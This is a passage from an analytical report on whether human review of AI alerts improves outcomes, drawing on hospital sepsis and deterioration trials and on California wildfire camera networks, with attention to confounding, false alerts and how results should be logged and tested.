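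Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients whose physicians could receive warnings had died, compared with 4.3% of the others, or roughly one fewer death for every 140 patients. The reduction occurred mainly among patients with high-risk electrocardiograms, who also received more intensive care, as one would expect if the warnings were responsible. The fall in deaths from heart disease among these high-risk patients, from 2.4% to 0.2%, is harder to believe. Few treatments reduce deaths by more than 90%, and a warning message is even less likely to. The confidence interval is also wide, from a 44% reduction to a 99% reduction. Lin and colleagues say they do not yet know exactly how the warnings reduced deaths. Most of them may also profit if the software is sold outside Taiwan's military hospitals.

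*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* tested a similar idea, using AI to look for signs of a weakly pumping heart in electrocardiograms. The trial found no difference in deaths (4.3% with the AI and 4.5% without) or in how many patients had an echocardiogram, the ultrasound scan that can confirm the problem (17.1% and 17.3%). An AI warning is unlikely to help patients if it doesn't lead doctors to order more scans.

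#### A coloured icon and fewer deaths

The largest reported benefit comes from *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024), which tested a system that does not interrupt staff. Nurses who are worried about a patient tend to check on them more often and write more notes, sometimes well before the vital signs change. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues built a model that searches hospital records for this pattern. Every hour it gives each patient a green, yellow or red icon on the list that nurses, doctors and other prescribers see when they log in. They can click on the icon for details but don't have to respond, and the hospitals did not change their rules for dealing with deteriorating patients.

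The trial randomised 74 wards and intensive care units in four US hospitals and covered 60,893 hospital stays. After adjustment for differences between patients, the risk of death was 35.6% lower in units that had the icons. The death rate was 0.55% with the icons and 0.95% without them, which NEJM Journal Watch converts to one death prevented for every 250 patients. Patients in units with the icons were also about 25% more likely to have an unplanned transfer to intensive care. Rossetti and colleagues suggest that doctors transferred these patients early enough to help.

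Twelve of the 37 units without icons were intensive care units, where more patients die, compared with nine of the 37 units with icons. The main analysis adjusts for this difference, but the raw percentages do not, so they call for some caution.

The analysis also counted only each patient's first serious event, so it left out the death of any patient who had first had an unplanned transfer to intensive care. Because the icons led to more transfers, this rule could make them seem to prevent more deaths than they did, but it is unlikely to explain the whole result. At the rates in the other units, the units with icons would have had about 58 fewer transfers and 133 more deaths. Even if all 58 extra transfers had ended in uncounted deaths, more than half of the gap in deaths would remain.

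Unlike most alerts, the system gets its information from people. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, Rossetti says it makes nurses' instincts "visible to the entire care team". The icon shows a nurse's concern to the doctor, who can order treatment, and the nurse doesn't have to argue for it.

#### Why similar alerts had different results

*Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, an October 2026 review, distinguishes AI built into clinicians' work from AI that only delivers passive alerts. CONCERN does not fit neatly into either category, because its icon was passive but patients still seem to have benefited.

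A trial in Virginia covered 10,422 visits to an 85-bed ward for heart patients, where staff could see a display of each patient's changing risk but, as with CONCERN, did not have to respond. According to *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, the display did not improve patients' outcomes. It drew on readings from bedside monitors, which staff could already see, whereas CONCERN may have given doctors new information. This would fit the theory that a person and a machine do better together only if each has information the other lacks, but two trials in different hospitals are not enough to confirm it.

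It also matters whether the person who receives the alert can act on it. *A trial of a real‐time Alert for clinical deterioration in Patients hospitalized* (2013) describes a randomised trial on eight general wards between 2007 and 2011. A later paper from the same hospital, *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts*, reports that alerts sent only to the nursing units did not demonstrably improve patients' outcomes. The hospital's next trial therefore sent the alerts to a rapid response team, whose job is to come and examine the patient.

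### Sepsis and heart attack alerts

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suits alerts because early treatment matters and the first signs are easy to miss. The largest of these trials, SCREEN, used a simple rule instead of machine learning. The system raised an alert if a patient had at least two of fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state within twelve hours. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the alert went to the patient's nurse and physician, and the hospital expected them to acknowledge it and document their response. The hospital's record system then guided them through an assessment and suggested tests and treatment.

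Arabi and colleagues published the results in 2025, and Critical Care Reviews, a website that appraises medical trials, has analysed them in detail. The trial covered 60,055 admissions to five hospitals in Saudi Arabia. It used a stepped-wedge design, in which all wards began with the alerts hidden and groups of wards switched to visible alerts one after another in random order. This design eventually gives every ward the new system, but most patients with visible alerts arrive later than most patients without them.

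The delay coincided with the COVID-19 pandemic. On admission, 11.8% of patients with visible alerts had COVID-19, compared with 5.2% of the others. The raw death rates were 3.2% with visible alerts and 3.1% without. After adjustment for time and other differences, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts (confidence interval 7% to 23%). The benefit appears only after this adjustment, so its estimated size depends on how well the statistical model accounts for the pandemic.

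Nurses acknowledged 73% of the alerts and physicians 72%. Patients who set off a visible alert were about twice as likely to get intravenous fluids within twelve hours as those whose alert was hidden (14.4% and 6.8%), and more of them received new antibiotics (80.8% and 72.2%). But there were also signs of harm. After adjustment, the odds of a new *Clostridioides difficile* infection, a bowel infection that antibiotics can bring on, were 30% higher with visible alerts, and the odds of needing dialysis for the first time were 20% higher. Infections with drug-resistant bacteria were less common with visible alerts. Counting how many staff follow an alert isn't enough, because every response to a false alert exposes a patient to treatment they may not need.

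A smaller trial in Thailand randomly assigned groups of patients in one emergency department to machine-learning sepsis alerts or usual care. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reports that 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60% under usual care. By three hours after arrival, the gap had narrowed to 5.5 percentage points. Faster antibiotics are a plausible benefit, but antibiotic timing measures what staff did, and SCREEN shows that more treatment can also do harm.

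Emergency departments have tested alerts for heart attacks too. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* presents the randomised trial ARISE as a successful example. In it, AI readings of electrocardiograms helped staff decide which patients had the kind of heart attack that needs the most urgent treatment.

### The missing trial of review itself

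All of these trials tested whether an alert improves on the staff alone, and none randomised the review step itself. Lee and colleagues' search found no such trial in emergency dispatch. The full-compliance estimates from Copenhagen and Sweden are the nearest substitutes.

| Trial | Who received the alert | What they could do | Staff with alerts compared with staff without | Review compared with direct action |
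|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | Dispatcher on the call | Ignore it or send a full response | No significant gain | Estimated afterwards |
| MADLAD | Ambulance dispatcher | Follow the ranking or choose another patient | Small, fragile gain | Estimated afterwards |
| Taiwan | Patient's physician | Order tests or treatment | Fewer deaths | Not studied |
| CONCERN | Nurses and prescribers | Look into it or carry on as usual | Fewer deaths | Not studied |
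| Virginia | Ward staff | Look into it or carry on as usual | No gain | Not studied |
| Eight wards, 2007 to 2011 | Nursing units | Assess the patient and call a doctor | No gain | Not studied |
| SCREEN | Patient's nurse and physician | Acknowledge, assess and treat | Fewer deaths after adjustment only | Not studied |

Software can hardly act by itself on many hospital alerts. A red icon does not identify what is wrong with the patient, so the software has no specific treatment to start. The question of whether to let software act alone makes more sense in dispatch, where the response to an alert can be as simple as sending a vehicle.

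A trial in Copenhagen could add a third group of calls, in which an ambulance leaves as soon as the software raises an alert while the dispatcher keeps talking to the caller. Researchers would have to record how many patients survived and how much longer other patients waited because ambulances were on unnecessary trips. Counting the cardiac arrests that got a full response would not be enough, because a system that acts on every alert will always do best on that measure. The estimate of 28 extra responses for each extra arrest doesn't include survival or the delays to other patients.

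The Swedish queue would be a safer place to start, because the patients are less urgent and one of them gets the ambulance whether or not a dispatcher makes the choice. A third group in which the ambulance automatically went to the patient with the highest score would show whether dispatchers' overrides make matters worse or reflect needs that vital signs do not capture.

*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sets out the plan for the next large trial, VITAL-MD, a stepped-wedge trial of cardiac arrest alerts in several South Korean hospitals. The first author works for VUNO, a company in Seoul. Like SCREEN, the trial will introduce the system in stages, so it can show what happens when staff receive the alerts but not what their review adds.

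## Records of hospital alerts in routine use

Hospital software records every alert and every click that follows it. These records cover many more patients than the trials and show how staff handle alerts outside experiments. But nobody assigned the alerts or the responses at random, so a difference in deaths may have other causes. Many studies also measure only the alerts' accuracy. According to *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, only three of 11 studies of machine-learning sepsis alerts measured what happened in practice.

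### TREWS, where the doctor answers the alert

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which searches hospital records for signs of sepsis. It marks the patient with an icon and does not interrupt staff. A doctor or other prescriber who clicks on the icon sees what raised the score and enters whether the patient currently has sepsis. A nurse can look at the alert first and pass it on.

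*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) covers two years of use of the TREWS alert system at five hospitals. The system screened 469,419 hospital visits and raised 31,591 alerts. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, 73% within three hours, and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated. In most such systems, staff respond to between 6% and 45% of alerts.

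A high response rate shows that staff used the system, but not that they judged the alerts well. The hospitals' records allow a rough check of that judgment, because researchers later used a computer rule to decide which patients had actually had sepsis.

| Clinician's answer | Sepsis by the later rule | No sepsis by the later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 5,388 | 5,256 |
| Rejected | about 2,200 | about 15,400 |

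Clinicians confirmed 71% of the real alerts and 25% of the false ones, so review raised the positive predictive value from about 27% to 51%. They rejected about seven false alerts for each real one. That would be a bad trade-off if rejection meant no treatment, but a doctor who rejects an alert can still start antibiotics later. Some rejections of real alerts were also correct at the time, because the patient had not yet developed sepsis.

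The later rule may overstate the reviewers' accuracy, because it counts a patient as having sepsis only if staff ordered tests or treatment for a suspected infection. If a doctor wrongly rejects an alert and nobody ever orders those tests or treatment, the patient is counted as not having sepsis and the rejection as correct.

One reason for the high response rate may be that TREWS delayed each alert until the patient showed signs of organ dysfunction. The developers chose this after clinicians asked for alerts they could verify. Waiting gives the reviewer something to check at the bedside, but the warning comes later.

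Henry and colleagues also interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at one of the hospitals. The clinicians considered themselves ultimately responsible for diagnosis and treatment, and the doctors relied on their own judgement when they disagreed with the system. One emergency doctor said the system "can't help you with what it can't see". In theory, a reviewer needs a separate source of evidence to improve on a machine, and these clinicians had one. But they rarely had time to study the system's explanations, and some feared that colleagues would stop assessing patients for themselves.

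### Why prompt confirmation doesn't prove that review saved lives

The best-known TREWS result comes from Adams and colleagues (2022), who studied 6,877 patients with sepsis. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (Azamfirei, Cehan and colleagues, 2026) reports that mortality in this study was 3.3 percentage points lower (confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) among patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed within three hours, after adjustment for differences between the patients.

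An invented example shows how such a gap can arise even if confirmation has no effect. Suppose 1,000 patients with sepsis set off an alert. The signs are clear in 600 of them, of whom 10% die. The other 400 also have illnesses that make the sepsis harder to recognize, and 20% of them die. Doctors promptly confirm 80% of the clear cases but only 30% of the unclear ones.

| | Clear cases | Confusing cases | Deaths | Death rate |
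|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed within three hours | 480 | 120 | 72 | 12% |
| Not confirmed within three hours | 120 | 280 | 68 | 17% |

The patients whose doctors promptly confirmed the alert have a death rate five percentage points lower, even though confirming it prevented no deaths. Statisticians call this confounding. Researchers can remove it by comparing clear cases only with each other, and confusing cases likewise, but only if the records show which cases were clear.

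In the TREWS records, clinicians were more likely to reject alerts about sepsis patients who lacked key symptoms or were severely ill in other ways. They also rejected real alerts more often in the evening and at night. Staff were less likely to respond within three hours when their unit had received many alerts in the previous day. A slow response could therefore indicate a harder case or a busier ward, and either could raise the risk of death.

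In Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*, Adams answers the objection about overwhelmed wards. He says the team controlled for as many factors as it could and that ward conditions had little effect on how clinicians responded. That is a reasonable answer about wards, but differences between clinicians are harder to control for, because hospital records do not measure attentiveness. Whether clinicians responded in time depended most on the clinicians themselves. Those who worked in the emergency department and those who had recently used the system were each about 22% more likely to do so. A doctor who answers alerts quickly may also chase laboratory results and return to the bedside sooner, in which case her patients would do better with or without TREWS.

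Patients also got their first antibiotic order sooner when a doctor confirmed the alert promptly, by an adjusted median of 1.85 hours. Confirmation could plausibly save lives this way. But a doctor who confirms an alert has just concluded that the patient has sepsis, and she might have ordered the antibiotics even without a confirmation step.

Confounding could also make prompt confirmation look less useful than it is, if the clearest cases were the sickest. So the result does not show that review is useless either.

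Even if prompt confirmation did save lives, the comparison would show only the benefit of speed. It cannot show whether doctors with alerts do better than doctors without them, because every patient had an alert, or whether they do better than alerts that trigger treatment automatically, because no patient was treated that way.

Later writers have often left out these cautions. Hadweh, Niset and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, write that mortality "was reduced" when clinicians acted on alerts within three hours. Azamfirei and colleagues, however, note that nobody randomised the clinicians' responses. Johns Hopkins and two of the developers are entitled to revenue from a licence agreement with the company Bayesian Health.

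### Kaiser Permanente's remote nurses

Kaiser Permanente, a large healthcare organisation in California, set up a separate desk where staff review the software's alerts before they reach the ward. Its Advance Alert Monitor estimates the risk that a ward patient will deteriorate within 12 hours. *Predicting Patient Deterioration*, a review of 46 papers on such tools, traces the system to a series of models by Escobar and colleagues.

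When a patient's score passes the threshold, the alert goes to a nurse in a remote centre, so the ward staff do not have to deal with the raw alerts. The remote nurse reads the patient's record and, if she thinks the alert needs a response, contacts the rapid response team at the hospital. A nurse from that team then assesses the patient and agrees a plan with the doctor.

Kaiser introduced the system at 19 hospitals in stages between August 2016 and February 2019. Escobar and colleagues (2020) used the staggered start to compare hospital stays in which a patient crossed the alert threshold. The system was live during 15,487 of these stays. The other 28,462 were at hospitals that did not yet have it, so no nurse received an alert. After adjustment, the risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower with the system (confidence interval 10% to 22%).

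This comparison avoids the main problem with the TREWS result because it includes every patient who crossed the threshold, whatever the nurse decided. If she held back an alert and the patient died, the death still counted against the system, so the result was not inflated by including only the cases she found clearest.

The design has two other weaknesses. Kaiser did not randomize the order in which hospitals got the system, and, as in the SCREEN trial, patients with the system were treated at later dates on average. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes one way to deal with changes over time, which Verma and colleagues used for CHARTwatch, a Canadian alert system. They compared 13,649 admissions to general medicine, where staff began to receive alerts, with 8,470 admissions to other units that had none. If, for example,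 deaths fell from 3% to 2% on the wards with alerts and from 3% to 2.5% on the others, only the extra half a percentage point would count as a possible effect of the alerts.

Kaiser's result also cannot show how much the remote nurses contributed. The comparison hospitals lacked the alerts, the remote nurses and the visits that followed, so the 16% is the combined effect of all three. The nurses may have helped by sparing the wards from false alarms, but they may also have held back alerts that warranted a visit. To measure the nurses' effect separately, Kaiser would have needed some hospitals where alerts went straight to the rapid response team.

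Other deterioration alerts have a mixed record. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* covers six studies that reported hospital deaths. Four found fewer deaths with alerts in use, but only one reduction was statistically significant. Two research groups found significant reductions in other measures, such as deaths within 30 days of the first alert.

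### The Epic Sepsis Model and alert fatigue

Epic Systems, which sells hospital record software, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Outside researchers then tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. According to Azamfirei and colleagues, it detected 33% of sepsis cases and had a positive predictive value of 12%, or about seven false alerts for every real one.

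Many of the correct alerts may also have come too late to be useful. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, so a doctor's own suspicion of infection could raise the score. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this by Kamran and colleagues. They measured the model's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. Its AUROC was 0.62 overall, but 0.47 when the researchers used only the predictions it made before treatment began.

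*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) reports, citing Edelson and colleagues, that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. Mirugwe attributes this to alert fatigue and workload as much as to the model's errors. The figure is not directly comparable with the 89% for TREWS, which counts each hospital visit once and accepts an evaluation entered at any time. If a system sends six alerts about one patient and a nurse acknowledges only the first, the acknowledgment rate is 17%, even though she looked at the patient.

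A doctor loses nothing by closing an alert unread if the patient is already on antibiotics, but the habit can carry over to alerts that matter. Clinicians who used TREWS remembered their hospital's previous sepsis alert as repetitive. One doctor told Henry and colleagues about getting repeated prompts for another blood test, even after recording that the patient did not have sepsis.

#### The second version

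Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version predicted sepsis better than the first at every site. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, its positive predictive value ranged from 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version, but more than 100 still used the first.

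The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital cannot safely copy another's threshold. The workload also depends on what counts as an alert. The 13% to 26% range counts each patient once over a whole stay. If every score above the threshold counts as a separate alert, and an alert is correct only when sepsis follows within 12 hours, between one in 21 and one in 35 alerts is correct. Wong and colleagues found that silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts without making the rest more accurate.

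Dutta and colleagues ran the new version silently at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts. Clinicians did not see the scores, so the alerts could not prompt the tests and antibiotics that would later count as evidence of sepsis. Wong and colleagues could not rule out that the alerts had this effect, because their hospitals were already using them.

At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases, but it flagged 21% of all visits, and only 11% of the flagged visits involved sepsis. Across the nine hospitals, it flagged about 250 patients a day, of whom about 29 had sepsis. At ten minutes per check, reviewing them all would take nearly 42 hours of staff time a day. Under two other official definitions of sepsis, only about 6% to 7% of flagged visits were true cases. Unlike the first version, the new model kept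 most of its accuracy when the researchers left out predictions made after doctors had ordered cultures or antibiotics.

Neither evaluation measured whether patients did better. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that suggests an Epic sepsis alert improved outcomes. That study, by Cull and colleagues (2023), found that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after one hospital system introduced the first version of the alert. However, it identified patients by billing codes, and an alert can change which patients are given a sepsis code. Suppose a hospital records 100 severe cases in a year and 20 of those patients die. The next year it has the same numbers, but alerts lead staff to record 50 mild cases as well, and one of those patients dies. The recorded death rate falls from 20% to 14% even though the alerts prevented no deaths.

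### Pooled results from emergency departments

Combining many studies gives a more precise estimate but does not remove a bias the studies share. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (Kim, Ko and colleagues, 2024) pooled 22 studies with 19,580 patients. In the 18 studies that reported deaths, the relative risk of death with an alert system was 0.81 (confidence interval 0.71 to 0.91). Since about 14% of patients overall died, this would mean two or three fewer deaths per 100 patients if the alerts caused the difference.

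Only one of the 22 studies was randomised. Many of the others compared patients from before and after a hospital introduced alerts, often a year or more apart, so other parts of sepsis care may have changed too. Most hospitals introduced a treatment protocol along with the alert, and a protocol could save lives by itself. In ten of the studies, the alert was a manual step, such as an announcement in the department, rather than an electronic alert.

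Kim and colleagues report a significant reduction in deaths with electronic alerts (0.78) but not with the others (0.86). The confidence intervals overlap widely, so this is weak evidence that software was better than an announcement. The largest study in their analysis, by Berger, Birnbaum and colleagues (2010), found that a computerised alert increased blood testing but did not reduce deaths. Among earlier meta-analyses, one covering 36 studies found 29% fewer deaths, but another covering 16 found no significant reduction.

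The pooled figure is close to the 15% reduction in SCREEN, which makes a real benefit more believable. However, Kim and colleagues did not compare ways of reviewing an alert.

### What a hospital should log

A hospital that reports only how many alerts its staff answered cannot tell careful review from routine clicking. If two nurses each answer 100 alerts, of which 20 are real, the hospital would report the same number for both, even if one checked every alert and the other clicked through them all.

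| | Nurse A | Nurse B |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts answered | 100 | 100 |
| Alerts confirmed | 40 | 40 |
| Real alerts confirmed | 16 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| False alerts confirmed | 24 of 80 | 32 of 80 |
| Positive predictive value after review | 40% | 20% |

Both nurses have a perfect response rate and confirm the same number of alerts. But Nurse B is as likely to confirm a false alert as a real one, so the hospital would do just as well picking 40 alerts at random. If managers set a target for the response rate, they will encourage more reviewers to work like her.

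To see the difference, the hospital needs to record more than the click:

- the score, the threshold and the version of the model
- when the alert appeared, when someone opened it and when someone examined the patient
- the reviewer's answer, her reason and what new evidence she used
- how many other alerts and patients she had at the time
- which tests and treatments staff had already ordered before the alert, and which they ordered afterwards
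- what happened to the patient, including patients whose alerts she rejected or never opened

The time of the first treatment order is particularly useful for judging whether review affects care. If most confirmed alerts concern patients who were already on antibiotics, review mainly adds paperwork. If reviewers often examine a patient and then change the treatment, they are probably doing more than acknowledging alerts, although the hospital still has to find out whether the changes help.

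The hospital also needs a fair way to decide which alerts were correct. Experienced clinicians could read a random sample of records without seeing the reviewer's answer. The sample should include rejected alerts, so that a wrong rejection is not counted as right just because nobody tested the patient. It should also include patients who had no alert, because TREWS raised none for 18% of the patients with sepsis.

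Even good records would not remove confounding. A hospital with remote nurses could address it by sending a random tenth of alerts straight to the rapid response team and letting the nurses screen the rest. It would then compare deaths, transfers to intensive care and unnecessary visits between the two groups, including patients whose alerts the nurses held back.

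## Records of wildfire cameras and disaster warning systems

Wildfire camera networks publish many figures about confirmed fires but very few about rejected alerts, because a small fire can burn out before anyone sees it. Rejected alerts are easier to check in a hospital, which can usually find out what happened to a patient whose alert a nurse rejected.

### ALERTCalifornia, where fire staff check the alert

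The University of California San Diego runs ALERTCalifornia, a network of more than 1,200 cameras on peaks, towers and buildings. Each camera turns a full circle every two minutes, taking 12 photos, according to Rogers in *Over 1,000 AI cameras help spot Calif. wildfires*. Software from DigitalPath searches the photos for smoke. Since September 2023, all 21 emergency command centres of Cal Fire, the state's fire agency, have received the software's alerts.

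Each alert gives an estimated location and a percentage of certainty, according to ALERTCalifornia. Staff receive it as a text message, an automated phone call and an on-screen message, according to GovTech's *California's High-Tech Approach to Preventing Wildfires*. It goes to the command centre, which can send engines, and to a regional intelligence centre. A red box marks the suspected smoke, and the reviewer can turn the camera and zoom in. She can also check other cameras, heat-detecting satellites and crews on the ground, according to KESQ's *How firefighters are leveraging artificial intelligence technology to detect wildfires*. She therefore has the separate evidence that, in theory, a reviewer needs to improve on a machine's judgement.

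Command centre staff can reject an AI alert or start a response. SeLegue, Cal Fire's intelligence chief, said in Firehouse's *FireFusion 2025* that staff can also enlarge a response if the camera shows a bigger fire than they expected. A Cal Fire battalion chief quoted in Martin's *Wildfire Prevention* says a human has to verify each alert.

Verification may not always come first. Asked in *How satellites and AI cameras are detecting wildfires* (Tracy, 2026) how far he trusts the system, SeLegue said that on receiving a detection "we're already starting the process of sending resources to it". Both accounts can be true if staff prepare a crew while they check the image. But the order affects how soon crews arrive. Suppose a check takes four minutes and the drive takes twenty. If engines wait for the check, they reach every real fire four minutes later. Leaving at once avoids that delay, but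 on a false alert the engines drive for about four minutes before turning back.

Cal Fire staff also answer yes or no to whether the software found a fire, and developers use the answers to train it. In Gulf News' *California turns to AI to help spot wildfires*, an intelligence specialist describes doing this with recorded video. A wrong rejection can therefore do more harm than missing one fire. If a reviewer marks faint smoke as fog and nobody corrects the label, the software may learn to ignore similar smoke.

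### Pano AI, where the company checks first

Pano AI, a company in San Francisco, sells a similar service to fire agencies, utilities and forestry companies for about $50,000 a year per camera. Its software also looks for smoke by day and heat by night, but Pano's analysts see the results before customers do. They compare each detection with the camera footage to rule out fog, dust and clouds, according to Scientific American's *Can AI stop wildfires before they start?*. Once they confirm an incident, the company notifies all its response partners at the same time, according to Pano AI's *PANO RAPID DETECT*.

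One alert can lead to separate decisions by different organizations. In March 2026, Pano's software flagged possible smoke in an Arizona forest, and analysts passed the alert to the state's forestry department and its largest electric utility. Pineda and Peterson (2026), in *Oregon and other states across the wildfire-prone Western US are using AI*, report that firefighters contained the blaze before it grew past 7 acres. The forestry department decides whether to send crews, and the utility decides whether to shut off power lines. Pano's analysts can prevent both actions by rejecting the alert, although Pano cannot take either action itself.

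The company's standard of proof therefore has a lot of influence. Its chief executive, Sonia Kastner, told Interlochen Public Radio's *AI is watching for wildfires across the drought-stricken West* (2026) that false alarms are the last thing crews already fighting fires want. But Falko Kuester, who helps lead ALERTCalifornia, told the engineering society ASCE (2024) that his team would rather be overcautious than miss a fire that could become extreme. A Google researcher working on fire-detecting satellites said in the same ASCE article that customers disagree too, with some agencies wanting to be told of every anomaly and others wanting fewer than 10% false positives.

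A county with two fire engines has reason to demand stronger evidence of a fire than a utility that only wants to watch the camera for ten minutes. If a vendor uses one standard to confirm incidents for both, that standard is probably wrong for at least one of them. A contract could solve this by letting each customer see the unconfirmed alerts, or at least a log of the rejected ones.

*AI Powered Cameras Look to Battle Alberta's Wildfires* (Gerow, 2026) reports that staff at ALERTWest, a separate camera platform, also review each detection in Alberta before they alert utilities and fire agencies.

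### How many fires the cameras found

Cal Fire's best-known figure is that the system alerted the agency to 3,600 fires in 2025, more than half of them before any emergency call. SeLegue gave the figure in an announcement by Axis Communications, which supplies cameras to the network, and SecurityInfoWatch published the announcement. Cal Fire's *Technological Innovation and Workforce Expansion* lists 3,600 fires among the agency's achievements from 2019 to 2026 but doesn't give a year for them. Other published figures are hard to reconcile with the 3,600.

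| Period | Fires the cameras detected | Detected before a call | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two months, 2023 | Not given | 77 | Los Angeles Times |
| First season | Over 1,200 | More than 30% | All Things FirstNet |
| 2024 | 1,668 | 636 (38%) | Rogers |
| 2025 | 3,600 | Over half | SecurityInfoWatch |
| 2025 | Not given | 915 | Interlochen Public Radio |

SeLegue is the source of both figures for 2025. If the cameras found 3,600 fires that year and 915 of them before the public did, the share is 25%, not over half. The 3,600 also seems too low to be the total since the system began. All Things FirstNet's *How AI Wildfire Detection Helps First Responders Find Fires Faster* gives over 1,200 for the first season, and adding the 1,668 from 2024 and the 915 from 2025 makes more than 3,780. The 915 may belong to another network, since ALERTWest counts more than 900 fires in California that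 it found before the public did in 2025, according to Axios' *How AI helps spot wildfires before 911 calls*. Cal Fire could resolve this by publishing the list of fires.

Sources also differ on what "before" means. Rogers reports that the cameras detected 636 fires in 2024 before anyone called 911. In *AI Cameras Catch Fires Early* (Heydenfeldt, 2025), SeLegue describes the same 636 as fires detected before staff had created a record in the dispatch computer. If a driver calls 911 at 2:00, the camera alert arrives at 2:01, and the dispatcher opens a record at 2:02, the fire counts as detected "before" under SeLegue's definition but not under Rogers's.

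The 2024 figures are the most useful because they can be compared with the total number of fires. Cal Fire's jurisdiction had 7,553 wildfires that year. The cameras detected 22% of them, and 8% before a call came in, so Cal Fire still learned of most fires in other ways. These percentages don't measure how well the software detects fire in an image, because many of the other fires may have started in towns, in canyons or beyond the reach of any camera.

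Information about false alerts is available only for the first two months. The Los Angeles Times' *As California fires worsen, can AI come to the rescue?* (2023) reported 128 incidents that the system raised before a call, of which Cal Fire confirmed 77 as fires. That is a positive predictive value of 60%, which is very good for a rare event unless staff had already discarded the obvious mistakes. The newspaper's data don't show whether they had, and later totals exclude unconfirmed alerts. Everyone who supplies the totals also has a stake in them. Cal Fire put at least $24 million into the network between 2019 and 2024, the university runs it, and Axis sells it equipment.

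### Why being first doesn't mean smaller fires

In one of the more impressive cases, the software flagged a fire near Grass Valley at 5:19 a.m. one day in September 2023. Firefighters were already there when the first emergency call came at 6:01, and they held the fire to less than a quarter of an acre. They arrived earlier than a call would have brought them, but any estimate of how large the fire would otherwise have become is a guess.

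In *The first five minutes* (Mori, 2026), ALERTCalifornia's founder, Neal Driscoll, estimates that the Trotter Fire, which crews stopped at 52 acres, might have spread to nearly 4,000 without the cameras. Microsoft published the article, helped develop the software and donates to the network. Driscoll knows fires well and may be right, but nobody can observe how the same fire would have spread without the cameras.

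Comparing average fire sizes can also mislead. In a hypothetical set of 100 fires, 60 burn slowly through damp undergrowth and end at 1 acre, and 40 spread quickly through dry grass and end at 50 acres, no matter who finds them first. Drivers soon notice the fast fires, so the cameras are first to find only 5 of those, but they are first to find 45 of the slow ones. The fires that the cameras found first average 5.9 acres and the others average 35.3, a sixfold difference, even though the cameras did not reduce the area burned.

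Kastner has compared early fire detection to cancer screening. The comparison is apt, and it suggests that results from only the fires that cameras detect could be misleading. Screening tends to find slow-growing cancers, because they cause no symptoms for longer, so patients whose cancers it finds can live longer than other patients even if treatment does nothing. Medical researchers deal with this by comparing deaths among everyone offered screening with deaths among everyone not offered it. A fire agency would likewise have to compare all the fires in areas with camera alerts, including those the cameras missed, with all the fires in similar areas without alerts.

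In the summer of 2023, six Cal Fire command centres had the AI alerts and the other 15 did not yet. Researchers could compare how fire sizes had changed since earlier summers in the two groups, but about three months is too short for a firm answer because a few large fires account for most of the damage. Cal Fire could get better evidence by switching on the alerts at new camera sites in random order over several years and recording each fire's final size, the buildings lost and the deaths. To test the reviewers as well, the agency could send one engine immediately to a random half of the alerts and wait for confirmation on the rest.

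Deaths would be the hardest outcome to change, because cameras gain the most time at night in remote places, where few people live. Residents with phones reported the Los Angeles fires of January 2025 almost as soon as they began, according to Rogers, and hurricane-force winds then drove the fires through the city. The cameras' ability to detect remote fires before people do would not have helped there.

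### What studies of the cameras have measured

Few studies come from people without a stake in the result. A 2022 trial in Alberta ran six companies' systems through a real fire season, but the public summary, FPInnovations' *Rising to the challenge to detect wildfires early*, contains no results. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concludes in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) that the effectiveness of these technologies is still being assessed.

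The most detailed account of Pano's review comes from a 2021 pilot with two utilities. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, was the technical adviser. EPRI's *360-Degree, AI-Based Imaging for Wildfire Situational and Locational Awareness* (2021) reports that the final version of the software detected 60% of test fires within four minutes of visible smoke and 85% within ten. Customers received more than 50 alerts, and over 90% were correct. Analysts screened the alerts before customers received them, so this accuracy figure reflects the software and the analysts together.

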